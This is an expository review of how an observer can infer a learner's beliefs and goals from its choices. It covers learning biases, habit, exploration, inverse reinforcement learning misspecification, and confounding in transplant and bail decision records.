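Now take an agent who knows that the option wins half the time, but hates missing so much that a miss counts as −0.5. This miss-averse agent values the option at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5), which is also 0.25. It prefers the sure 0.4 too, and at this win rate no other sure payment would separate it from the biased learner's average behaviour. Other win rates do:

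| Win rate | Value to the biased learner | Value to the miss-averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

If the option wins 90% of the time and the alternative is a guaranteed 0.8, the biased learner takes the 0.8, while the miss-averse agent takes the option.

This test assumes that a miss is equally unpleasant at every win rate. If a miss counted as −1.5 when the win rate is 0.9, the miss-averse agent would value the option at 0.75, like the biased learner. An agent could also know the true win rate p but decide as if it were p/(p + 3(1 − p)), which would match the biased learner's average at every win rate. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the observer has to rule out such agents by assumption.

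Watching the learner respond to each outcome clearly separates a biased learner from a miss-averse agent only when their estimates are far from where they settle. Suppose the miss-averse agent is also still learning, and moves its estimate 0.1 of the way towards every outcome, counting a miss as −0.5. After a win, it changes its estimate exactly as the biased learner does. From an estimate of b, a miss lowers the biased learner's estimate by 0.3b and the miss-averse agent's by 0.1(b + 0.5). Both falls equal 0.075 when b is 0.25, which is where both estimates settle. At 0.9, a miss lowers the biased learner's estimate by 0.27 and the miss-averse agent's by 0.14, so an optimistic learner's early rounds are the most informative.

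Anyone who wants to help needs to know which kind of agent they are dealing with. If the biased learner hears the true win rate and believes it, it switches to the option and gains an average of 0.1 per round. To keep that gain, it has to rely on the stated win rate instead of its own running estimate. If it goes on updating in the same way, its average belief drops from 0.5 to below 0.4 again within three rounds. The miss-averse agent already knows the win rate, and an assistant that pushed it towards the option would leave it worse off by 0.15 per round by its own standards.

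Researchers who study risk-taking face the same ambiguity. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows that learners who perceive rewards on a curved scale can have the risk preferences that researchers usually attribute to unequal learning rates.

### Unbiased learners who appear biased

In experiments, people usually seem to learn more from wins than from misses when the outcome comes from an option they chose, which psychologists call positivity bias. If they also see what the other option would have paid, they appear to learn more from its misses than from its wins. Together, these tendencies make up confirmation bias, since both support the choice the person made. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, conclude that people do not take in new information objectively,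 and report that the same pattern appears across species.

Such a bias would distort an observer's view of what a person wants. Suppose two options both pay half the time, and someone who keeps choosing A moves their beliefs 0.3 of the way towards outcomes that support the choice and 0.1 of the way towards the others. The belief about A then settles at an average of 0.75 and the belief about B at 0.25. An observer who assumed correct beliefs would conclude that this person values a win from A three times as much as a win from B.

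The evidence for these biases comes mostly from fitting models with constant learning rates. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated Bayesian learners, which have neither bias, and fitted the usual model to their choices. The fitted parameters showed both biases.

The reason is that a Bayesian learner's rate falls with experience. Under the counting rule from the first section, the belief after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the next outcome is r, which is 1 or 0, the belief becomes (s + 1 + r)/(n + 3). Since s + 1 equals (n + 2) times the old belief,

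new belief = ((n + 2) × old belief + r) / (n + 3) = old belief + (r − old belief) / (n + 3)

The learning rate is therefore 1/(n + 3) for both wins and misses. It falls from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/27 for the twenty-fifth.

Godara traces the false biases to how often learners switch between options. Suppose again that both options pay half the time and the learner sees all the outcomes. With a constant, unbiased learning rate of 0.3, the two beliefs are typically about 0.3 apart by chance, but a single round in which the preferred option doesn't pay and the other does can erase that gap. A Bayesian learner's beliefs are typically 0.25 apart after two rounds and still 0.13 apart after 24. By then, such a round closes the gap by only about 0.04, so the learner seldom switches.

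A learner whose learning slows down over time seldom switches between options. A learner with confirmation bias also seldom switches, because its beliefs about the two options become very different. A model with constant learning rates cannot represent the slowdown, so it can reproduce the low number of switches only by making the rates unequal. The observer then interprets the unequal rates as a bias.

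Godara refitted data from an earlier experiment in which people saw the outcomes of both options. Lower numbers mean a better fit in both of the last two columns, and the last column penalizes models for each number they have to estimate:

| Model | Numbers estimated | Misfit | Misfit with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 9.48 | 22.13 |
| Constant rate, no bias | 2 | 9.12 | 24.59 |
| Confirmation bias | 3 | 6.89 | 23.31 |
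| Constant rates, no restrictions | 5 | 6.14 | 28.17 |

The Bayesian model came out ahead with the penalty and best described most of the participants, but its lead over the confirmation-bias model depends on which penalty is used. Under the Akaike criterion, another common penalty that is milder here, the confirmation-bias model would lead with a score of 19.8 to the Bayesian model's 21.0 (lower is better). Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian and suggests that a mixture of falling rates and some bias may describe them better. If so, studies that assume constant rates have overstated the bias.

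The two models predict different beliefs at the end of the task. If both options win half the time, the Bayesian learner believes its favourite has a win rate of about 0.5, while the biased learner in the example believes the rate is 0.75. Godara proposes training people separately on a new option with a win rate between these beliefs, such as 0.6, and then offering it against the favourite. The Bayesian learner should switch to the new option, while the biased learner should stay with its favourite.

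A biased learner who learns about the new option in training by choosing it will overestimate that option too. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, its belief would settle at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82, and it would switch just as the Bayesian learner does. To avoid this, the experimenter could state the odds or make the training choices for the person. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* (Chambon, Théro and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments that found confirmation bias after free choices but not after choices that the experimenters imposed.

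### Repeating a choice out of habit

People may also repeat a choice simply because they have made it before. Models of habit give each option a trace that records how often the learner has recently chosen it. The trace moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 when the learner chooses the option, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 when it doesn't. The traces then affect the next choice alongside the beliefs:

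log-odds of A = sensitivity × (belief in A − belief in B) + habit strength × (trace of A − trace of B)

If the fraction is 0.2, choosing A five times in a row raises its trace from 0 to 0.67. With a habit strength of 1 and a sensitivity of 3, that trace affects the next choice as much as believing A is better by 0.22. An observer who leaves out habit will conclude that the learner believes this, or that it likes A for some other reason. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* (2022) attributes people's pursuit of hard-to-get targets to this tendency to repeat choices.

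Katahira warned in 2018 that habit can also look like biased learning. A habitual learner may take full account of a miss and still repeat its choice. A model without habit can fit that repeat only by giving the miss little weight. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, reproduced this error in simulations and also found the reverse, in which biased learners appeared to have habits when the model left out bias. They proposed a hybrid model that includes both, which recovered the true values in their simulations.

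Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, applied a hybrid model to nine experiments with 363 participants. Including habit in the model reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained in most of the experiments and in the combined results.

The question remained open. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, took ten experiments from the same literature and fitted each participant's choices with a model that included habit but no bias. They used the fitted values to simulate 1,001 records per participant, then fitted the hybrid model to these records. These fits showed a confirmation bias in nearly all the experiments, although none of the simulated learners had one.

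Part of the problem was the standard fitting method, which assumes in advance that habits are probably weak. This assumption made the estimated habits too weak, and the rest of their effect appeared as a false bias in learning. Dropping the assumption reduced the false bias but did not remove it. In simulations of one common design, the false bias disappeared only with about 7,000 choices per person, whereas experiments of this kind usually collect 200 to 400.

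Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compare the bias measured in real participants with the false bias that habit alone would produce in the same experiment. They measure bias as the absolute difference between the two learning rates and as the difference relative to their sum. The absolute difference exceeded the false bias in five of the ten experiments, compared with six under the older method. The relative difference exceeded it in only four, compared with eight. When all ten experiments were combined, both measures still showed a bias (p < 0.001).

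Habit alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the simulated learners in this comparison had constant learning rates, so the result does not rule out Godara's explanation. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list falling learning rates among the other processes that could make people repeat their choices.

They also checked whether simple patterns of behaviour can separate bias from habit. Biased learners develop a strong preference between two equally good options, and they are slow to adapt when the better option becomes the worse one. Habitual learners do both as well, so neither pattern distinguishes the two. Katahira proposed a statistical test based on how the last two rewards combine to affect the next choice. It worked for habitual learners in his original task but gave false alarms in an ordinary bandit task.

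Their own proposal uses four options, with average payoffs of 1 or 2 and either a wide or a narrow spread. The participant first learns about them in two pairs, each with one better and one worse option, and sees all the outcomes. The pairs then change, so that each contains two options with the same average, and the participant chooses without feedback:

| Kind of learner | Choice between the two better options | Choice between the two worse options |
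|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
| Habit, no bias | No preference | No preference |
| Likes risk | Wide spread | Wide spread |

A learner with confirmation bias mostly chose the better options during training, so it gave their best results too much weight. It mostly rejected the worse options, so it gave their worst results too much weight. Both errors are larger for options with a wide spread, because their results are more extreme. A Bayesian learner would have no systematic preference in either pair, because it learns all four averages without bias. The design would therefore also test Godara's explanation. So far, the predictions come from simulations.

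A bias towards good news may be useful. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated 1,000 learners over 200 generations, replacing the worst 5% in each generation with copies of the best 5%. When the two options had win rates of 25% and 75%, this bias evolved in every run, while habit evolved in only 36% of the runs that began with random learners. With win rates of 45% and 95%, most runs produced a bias towards bad news instead. An observer therefore shouldn't assume that removing a bias would help the learner. However, these learners had constant learning rates, so the simulations don't show that a bias beats a rate that falls with experience.

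### Bad luck and curiosity

A learner can avoid a good option even if it has no bias, no habit and no dislike of misses. Suppose it faces the original choice between a sure 0.4 and an option that yields 1 with probability 0.5, but sees that option's outcome only if it chooses it. It uses the counting rule and keeps choosing that option as long as its belief is at least 0.4.

The learner starts with a belief of 0.5, so it tries the option. Half the time, the first try is a miss, its belief falls to 1/3, and it takes the sure 0.4 from then on. If the first try is a win, it can still give up later, for example after three misses in a row. About 70% of such learners give up on the option for good, although it is better and they all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

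Jerker Denrell and James March described this in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one. A learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but one that underestimates it stops choosing it and never finds out, like Russo and colleagues' greedy learner. This happens most with options whose payoffs vary, because these can give poor results by chance. The greedy learner would not have abandoned an option that returned exactly 0.5 every time.

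An observer will see most such learners settle on the sure payment and may conclude that they dislike risk. The effect can also hide a bias towards good news. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated learners choosing between a sure 0 and an even chance of winning or losing a point. Learners with a bias of the size usually measured in people preferred the safe option, and only a much stronger bias made them prefer the gamble.

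Exploration causes the opposite mistake, in which the observer overestimates how much the learner values an option. Suppose a learner has seen 60 wins in 100 tries of A and one win in two tries of B. Under the counting rule, it believes that A wins 60% of the time and B 50%. If it adds an exploration bonus of one standard deviation to each estimate, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.72, so it chooses B. An observer who assumes the learner always takes what it thinks best must conclude that it values a win from B at least 1.2 times as much as a win from A. An assistant acting on this conclusion would keep supplying B long after the learner had found out what it wanted to know about B.

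Unlike a real liking for B, curiosity about B fades as the learner gains experience with it. An observer with a short record can distinguish the two more directly by showing the learner B's outcome in every round, whatever it chooses, so that it doesn't need to pick B to learn about it. The last round also helps to distinguish them if the learner knows it is the last, because information then has no further use.

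### When the observer sees only choices

Most of these tests require the observer to know which outcomes the learner saw. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without this knowledge. In the simplest case, a learner misperceives a fixed share of its outcomes. Suppose an option wins 80% of the time, but the learner overlooks one win in four. It experiences a win rate of 60%, so its choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an accurate learner whose option wins 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove this for Thompson samplers that start from the same beliefs. An observer who sees only the choices of two such learners therefore cannot tell which one is biased, however many choices they see.

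They also study a form of confirmation bias in which a learner overlooks more misses the more it believes in an option. In one simulation, a learner that was 90% sure of a win noticed only one miss in a hundred. Such a learner can settle on a poor option and never leave it. After 1,000 rounds, these learners had lost 17 times as much reward as accurate learners.

Nobody has shown whether choices alone can reveal this second kind of bias, but an observer who can interfere with the outcomes can detect it. The observer makes the option fail several times in a row. An accurate learner comes to expect less from the option and switches to another, while the biased learner barely lowers its expectations. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to distinguish the two types reliably. A version that let the learners choose freely took 27 rounds.

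These numbers are optimistic, because the biased learners in that test began by noticing only about one miss in 3,600. The test takes longer for weaker biases and can fail completely for a learner that overlooks a fixed share of its wins. Biechy and colleagues also say that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. They recommend giving users verifiable evidence, with the users' consent and where little is at stake.

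### Inferring the bias together with the goal

The observer can give each explanation a probability and update it with every choice, instead of settling on one in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In its model, people discount a reward d steps away by dividing it by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and one-day steps, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, that person will change their mind and take the $100.

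In the main example from Evans and colleagues, someone walks through a small town to get lunch. Twice, the person ends up at a donut shop. On a third trip, they take a longer route that avoids passing a donut shop and eat at a vegetarian cafe. A standard method infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the third trip as a random error. Their method also allows for the possibility that the person prefers the cafe but finds donuts hard to resist at close range, which would explain the detour. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed that the person prefers the cafe.

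Neither number is far from a coin toss, and the 54% has a margin of error of seven points. The agreement also shows only that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's, since nobody knows what an imaginary walker wants. The example is more useful as a warning against assuming that people want most what they choose most often. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain single trips without telling them what the walker knew, false beliefs were among the most common explanations. For the detour, for instance, some suggested that the walker was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

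The same approach works for the biased learner and the miss-averse agent. Suppose the observer starts out thinking the two are equally likely, the option wins 90% of the time, and the alternative is a sure 0.8. With a choice sensitivity of 10, the biased learner, which values the option at 0.75, takes the sure payment with probability 0.62. The miss-averse agent, which values it at 0.85, does so with probability 0.38. Each time the agent takes the sure payment, the odds that it is the biased learner rise by a factor of about 1.65, so five such choices in a row raise the probability that it is the biased learner from 50% to 92%. If the option won 50% of the time, the factor would be 1, and the observer would learn almost nothing from any number of choices.

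This calculation compares only the explanations that the observer has included. If the agent is acting out of habit and habit is not among them, the observer may become confident in the wrong answer.

### How far a wrong model can distort the goal

In practice, every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred goal. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

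If the observer assumes a discount rate even slightly different from the agent's, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which two rewards are considered nearly unrelated. Small errors in the observer's assumptions about where actions lead can have the same effect.

Suppose the observer thinks the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A reward function could then include a bonus of 990 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The two cancel out, because 0.99 × 1,000 is 990, so the observer cannot rule out this reward function from behaviour. But if the agent's true factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 on entry, and the agent would gain 10 from each visit, far more than the ordinary rewards of around 1.

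This is a worst case. An observer who expects rewards to be small and simple would never propose such a room. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these results, provided the true reward is still among them. A plain bandit also has no later states, so errors about discounting or where actions lead cannot arise.

Another result, which does apply to bandits, is that two agents can behave almost identically and have opposite goals, as when one chooses A 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%. Mistaking one goal for the other is a serious error under the distance measure, which depends only on how a reward function ranks the policies and not on how much reward is at stake. When both agents are nearly indifferent, the mistake would lose little reward.

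Skalse and Abate (2022) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a common error, assuming the wrong choice sensitivity, does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies, because only the scale is wrong. But assuming the wrong update rule can change the ranking. An observer who treats the biased learner as unbiased will rank the sure 0.4 above an option that the learner would prefer if it knew the facts.

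### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose an observer sees someone repeatedly take a sure 0.4 instead of the option that pays 1 half the time. If the person believes what they are told and acts on it, three changes separate the main explanations:

| Why the person takes the sure 0.4 | After seeing the option's outcome every round | After hearing that the option pays half the time | After hearing the odds for the same choice in an unfamiliar form |
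|---|---|---|---|
| Gives misses too much weight | Still takes 0.4 | Takes the option | Takes the option |
| Dislikes misses | Still takes 0.4 | Still takes 0.4 | Still takes 0.4 |
| Gave up after bad luck | Takes the option | Takes the option | Takes the option |
| Strong habit | Still takes 0.4 | Still takes 0.4 | Takes the option |

An unfamiliar form might have new labels on a different screen, so the person has no earlier choices to repeat. A person may also have more than one of these reasons, and will then switch only some of the time.

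An observer who has only an old record cannot make these changes, but can use the check that Vidal-Perez and colleagues used for habit. The observer simulates people who have one of the rival explanations and no unusual goal, fits the intended model to their choices, and measures how strong a false goal the fit produces. A goal estimated from the real record needs further explanation only if it is clearly stronger than the false one. The record may also contain the variation that an experiment would have created. For example, if the same person faced options with known win rates of both 0.5 and 0.9, the observer can compare the choices at each rate, which is all the original test of the biased learner requires.

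## When a change in circumstances looks like a change of mind

Comparing a person's choices in an old record works only if the observer knows what else differed between the choices. Confounding by context occurs when something missing from the record affects both the case the person faced and the choice they made.

Suppose a clinician accepts 80% of liver offers for sturdy patients and 30% for frail ones. The clinician can see who is frail, but nobody records it. Over the years, the patients become frailer:

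| | Earlier years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are sturdy | 60% | 30% |
| Offers accepted for sturdy patients | 80% | 80% |
| Offers accepted for frail patients | 30% | 30% |
| All offers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| Log-odds of accepting | 0.41 | −0.20 |

The clinician's beliefs have not changed, but an observer who has only the overall rate will infer that the clinician used to think transplants were worth accepting and no longer does. If frailty were in the record, the observer would find the same 80% and 30% in both periods. A changing mix of patients is therefore harmless as long as the record describes it, and Chan and colleagues' model lets the mix of recorded cases change freely.

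An unrecorded change in circumstances can also hide a real change of mind. If the clinician had meanwhile started accepting 51% of offers for frail patients, the overall rate would have stayed at about 60%, and the observer would have seen no change.

The error can also appear in the weight of a feature the clinician never considers. Suppose the record includes age, which the clinician ignores. At first, 20% of younger patients and 60% of older ones are frail, so the clinician accepts 70% of offers for the younger group and 50% for the older. The inferred weight on being older is −0.85. Later, 40% of each group is frail and the clinician accepts 60% of offers for both, so the inferred weight is zero and the clinician seems to have stopped holding age against patients.

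### Several people in one record

The same arithmetic applies to a transplant centre with two surgeons who never change their minds. One accepts 80% of organ offers and the other accepts 30%. If the first surgeon's share of the offers falls from 60% to 30%, the centre's acceptance rate falls from 60% to 45%, which could look as if the surgeons had learned to be more cautious.

Work schedules can have a similar effect over shorter periods. Suppose each surgeon handles half the offers but works for weeks at a time, so consecutive offers nearly always go to the same person. The centre will then accept about 66% of offers that follow an acceptance and 41% of those that follow a refusal. A model with a memory can use each decision to predict the next, so it can look as if each acceptance raised the centre's opinion of transplants.

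Pooling also distorts real learning. If each year another of a centre's ten surgeons switches overnight from accepting 30% of offers to accepting 80%, the centre's acceptance rate rises by five percentage points a year. The pooled record looks like that of a single cautious learner, even though each surgeon changed abruptly.

Records that identify each decision-maker prevent these errors, provided the person named made the decision. But estimating each person's beliefs separately leaves fewer choices for each estimate. If ten surgeons share the offers equally, each estimate is about three times as uncertain as one for the whole centre. Identifying the surgeon also doesn't prevent errors caused by changes in frailty, since an individual surgeon's patients can change too.

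### Obeying a rule or believing in it

A new rule can change choices immediately without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose a doctor with a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 0 thinks a treatment has an effect of 1, and so gives it 73% of the time. If withholding it brought a penalty that mattered as much to the doctor as 2 units of effect, this would rise to 95%. A study that convinced the doctor that the effect was 3 would produce the same increase.

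The liver studies cannot distinguish a change of mind from a change in circumstances. Hüyük and colleagues found that two of the blood tests in the MELD score grew in importance, which could have happened because clinicians came to trust the score or because they merely followed a policy based on it. The researchers cite the policy as a reason for their model, noting that official scores drive organ allocation and are weighted sums of patient features.

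Their simulations treat obedience and learning alike. In one, the agent's sudden switch represents learning the true weights. In another, clinicians decide by waiting time, comply perfectly with a MELD-based rule while it is in force, and return to waiting time when it is withdrawn. The researchers represent both as changes in belief, and they count a method as accurate if it recovers the weights behind the choices. Recovering those weights is enough to check whether clinicians followed a guideline, but not whether they agreed with it.

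Withdrawing the rule gives better evidence of what people believe. Someone who only obeyed it will go back to the old practice, while someone who came to think the new practice was better has a reason to continue. Choices in cases that the rule doesn't cover help in the same way. Neither test is conclusive, because people may keep to an old rule out of habit, and a regulator who withdraws a rule because of new evidence may also change people's minds about it.

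### Why later choices may earn less

The order of an agent's choices can mislead an observer about its rewards as well as its beliefs. T-REX is meant to learn from a ranking of choices, and only when it has no ranking does it assume that later choices earn more. This assumption makes sense for a learner who improves while facing the same case repeatedly, but it can fail badly when the cases vary.

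Suppose the reward for giving someone a liver is minus the severity of their illness, so the true weight on severity is −1. Early on, a clinician chooses at random between patients with severities of 1 and 3 and earns −2 on average. Later, the clinician has learned to pick the less severe case every time, but the candidates now have severities of 3 and 5, so the reward falls to −3. The later choices earn more only if severity has a positive weight, so T-REX would infer that livers should go to the sickest patients.

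Hüyük and colleagues give this reason for T-REX's errors, which were above 1.4, about three times the 0.48 error from weighting every feature equally. This can happen even if patients don't get steadily sicker, because chance differences between cases can easily outweigh a small improvement in the choices.

The varying cases only partly explain T-REX's poor results. T-REX did just as badly on the agent that knew the true weights from the start. That agent's later choices were no better than its earlier ones, so the assumption that later choices are better was wrong for it whatever the cases were like. The uniform guess also contained some correct information, since it treated the features as counting against a match overall. The tests provide little evidence about how T-REX performs when someone has actually ranked the choices.

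### A learner misled by its own selection

In the examples so far, the observer gets the learner's beliefs or goals wrong. Sometimes the observer gets them right and the learner is wrong about the world.

Suppose a judge releases 60% of the defendants charged with a certain offence and detains the other 40% because they seem evasive. Of those released, 20% fail to appear in court. Of those detained, 50% would have failed to appear, but the judge never finds this out. A judge who forgets that the released defendants were the safer ones will conclude that 20% of all such defendants would fail to appear if released, when the true figure is 32%.

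An observer who infers a belief of 20% from this judge's later decisions is right. Correcting for the selection would give 32%, which is accurate for the defendants but isn't what the judge believes. The hot stove effect is similar. An observer who wants to know what the learner believed should not correct such errors.

### Showing a mistake despite private information

To show that a judge's belief is wrong, the observer also needs to know what the detained defendants would have done if released. The judge may have had good but unrecorded reasons for detaining them. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) works out when an observer can show a mistake anyway.

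Without further assumptions, we can excuse almost any set of a judge's decisions in two ways. We can suppose that the judge cares more about failures to appear for some types of defendant than for others, where any recorded detail can define a type, and so applies a different threshold to each. Or we can suppose that the judge had excellent private information and detained exactly those who would have failed to appear.

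Rambachan therefore assumes that some recorded characteristics, such as a defendant's history of missing court dates, affect the judge's prediction but not how much the judge minds each kind of mistake. The observer also needs an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court if released.

In this test, a judge with accurate beliefs and a fixed threshold releases everyone whose risk seems below the threshold and detains everyone whose risk seems above it. Any released group then has an average risk at or below the threshold, and any detained group has one at or above it. If a released group fails to appear more often than a detained group possibly could have if released, the judge has ranked the two groups wrongly. This holds whatever the judge noticed in court, because private information changes who is released or detained but not which group has the higher average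 risk.

The random assignment of cases to judges supplies the upper limit. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of a group, and 10% of those released fail to appear. A lenient judge, who receives similar defendants, releases 90%, of whom 12% fail to appear. Even if everyone the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear, the total for the whole group is at most

0.90 × 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.208

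The defendants the strict judge released account for 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 of this 0.208. The other 0.148 must come from the 40% whom the strict judge detained, so at most 37% of those detained would have failed to appear. If 45% of another group the strict judge released failed to appear, the judge could have detained some of that group in their place and had fewer failures with the same number of people in jail.

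In a 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan applied the test to bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The main dataset has 569,256 cases and 265 judges, and the test covers the 25 with the most cases. New York asks judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear, which makes the assumption about goals more plausible than it would be elsewhere. An algorithm sorted defendants into ten levels of risk, using the outcomes of people whom other judges had released.

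The table shows the share of the 25 judges who failed the test under different assumptions about what may affect their goals. The last column corrects for false alarms that arise from testing many judges at once.

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's goals | Failed the test | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

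Rambachan found that at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges, or at least five of them, make systematic mistakes. The results were similar when the outcome also included being arrested again.

Judges made the clearest errors about defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. Where the estimates were precise enough to show a direction, judges reacted too little to the difference in risk between these two groups. For example, a judge might treat true risks of 20% and 80% as if they were 33% and 67%. The same judges' decisions about other defendants were consistent with accurate beliefs.

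These results are good evidence that some judges' decisions are inconsistent with having both accurate beliefs and the assumed goals. They are weaker evidence that the judges' beliefs are mistaken, because the judges may have other goals. For example, a judge might be reluctant to jail people with jobs even if employed defendants are no more likely to appear in court.

The test also assumes that each judge's threshold stays the same for years, so a change in circumstances could still look like a mistake. Suppose a judge with accurate beliefs about risk jails defendants above a threshold of 50% when the jail is full and 20% when it has room. Defendants with a 40% risk go free when the jail is full, and defendants with a 25% risk go to jail when it has room. Pooling the two periods makes the judge seem to have ranked these groups wrongly.

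### Comparing people who receive similar cases

Random assignment can also help an observer separate differences in how people decide from differences in the cases they decide. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used it to estimate how often white and Black defendants in New York would commit misconduct if released. Without such an estimate, a difference in release rates might only reflect unrecorded differences in risk. They attribute two-thirds of the gap to the disparate impact of the decisions themselves.

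Comparing doctors can help detect a change of mind. If a hospital assigns patients to doctors at random and only one doctor starts accepting fewer offers, a general change in the patients is unlikely to be the cause. If all the doctors do, the cause may be the patients, a new rule, or something all the doctors learned.

Comparing two doctors' acceptance rates over time can still mislead. Suppose doctor A accepts 80% of offers for sturdy patients and 30% for frail ones, while doctor B accepts 80% and 60%. When the share of sturdy patients falls from 60% to 30%, A's overall rate falls from 60% to 45%, and B's from 72% to 66%. The gap between them grows from 12 to 21 percentage points, though neither doctor changed their mind. Random assignment makes the doctors comparable within each period, but to compare the gap across periods, the observer must also assume that any unrecorded change in the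 patients would have changed both doctors' acceptance rates by the same amount.

### Copying someone who sees more than the observer

Researchers who train machines to imitate people have the same problem of missing information. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that unobserved confounders are generally present when an expert sees things that the imitator does not.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use the example of drones that film motorway traffic and record the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which the drivers can see. In a simple version, each driver uses the tail light of the car in front to choose correctly every time and earns a reward of 1. In the drone data, drivers in identical traffic seem to pick each action half the time. An imitator that copied this pattern perfectly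 would pick at random and earn 0.5 on average.

An observer inferring the drivers' beliefs would make an equally serious mistake. The drivers chose each action half the time, which gives log-odds of zero, so the observer would conclude that they saw no difference between the actions even though they knew exactly what to do.

Zhang and colleagues give a test for when imitation can match the expert's performance. The observer draws a diagram of what affects what, including anything missing from the record. Imitation is guaranteed to work if and only if holding some set of recorded variables fixed leaves no connection between the action and the reward except the action's own effect. The tail light example fails this test because the light affects both the driver's action and the reward. When the test fails, a good imitation is sometimes still possible, depending on the probabilities in the particular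 dataset.

Recording more variables doesn't always help. In one experiment, the tail light affected what the driver did but had no direct effect on the reward. The drone also recorded whether a car on the left was braking, which depended on both the tail light and the weather, and the weather affected the reward. A copy that used only the speed of the car in front almost exactly matched the expert's distribution of rewards, with an error of 0.0018. A copy that also used the left car's braking had an error of 0.29. Once the braking is held fixed, the tail light gives information about the weather, which creates a misleading link between the driver's action and the reward.

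Later work extends the approach but needs its own assumptions. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) generalizes the test to series of decisions and proves that imitation cannot be guaranteed when the test fails. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) allows for factors hidden from the observer, only some of which the expert sees. Its method uses earlier events to separate the expert's policy from temporary disturbances, so the observer must know the longest a disturbance can last. According to the paper, its assumptions don't hold in every application.

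*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) combines these ideas with inverse reinforcement learning for longer tasks. In the paper's tests, all the methods that ignored confounding failed to learn meaningful behaviour, while the new methods sometimes did better than the expert.

The aim of this work is to perform as well as the expert, which doesn't require knowing what the expert believed. It also assumes that the expert performs well enough to be worth matching, which a learner may not do early on.

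### How much missing information it would take

An observer who can't recover the missing information can ask how much of it would be needed to explain the choices. In the example of frail patients,

change in acceptance rate = (0.80 − 0.30) × change in the share of sturdy patients

A fall of 15 percentage points in the acceptance rate therefore requires the share of sturdy patients to fall by 30 points. If doctors who know the hospital say that share fell by at most 10 points, the change in patients explains no more than a third of the fall in the acceptance rate. If the clinician accepted 65% of offers for sturdy patients and 55% for frail ones, even a complete switch from sturdy to frail patients would lower the rate by only 10 points. The observer has to assume how strongly the hidden factor affects choices, but can repeat the calculation for a range of assumptions, which is called a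 sensitivity analysis.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole courses of treatment. In their example, one treatment is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and another is best for the rest. If nobody recorded blood pressure, doctors who always choose correctly seem to make a mistake 25% of the time.

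The method first fits one reward function to all the patients. It then keeps this function fixed and finds the smallest adjustment for each patient that makes the doctor's choices look close to optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures how much information may be missing. In simulated navigation tasks, the averages were 1.2 and 1.1 when the agent's route depended on one hidden fact, and 2.7 when it depended on two.

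They also studied the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care. When the method's only input was elapsed time, the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding features that were poor predictors of treatment barely changed this average, but adding all 14 recorded clinical variables reduced it to 5.6. The single reward function then matched 63% of the treatments, and the adjusted version matched 89%. The adjusted version should match more treatments because the method fits each adjustment to the treatments the patient received, so the fall from 13.7 to 5.6 is better evidence that the adjustments measure missing information.

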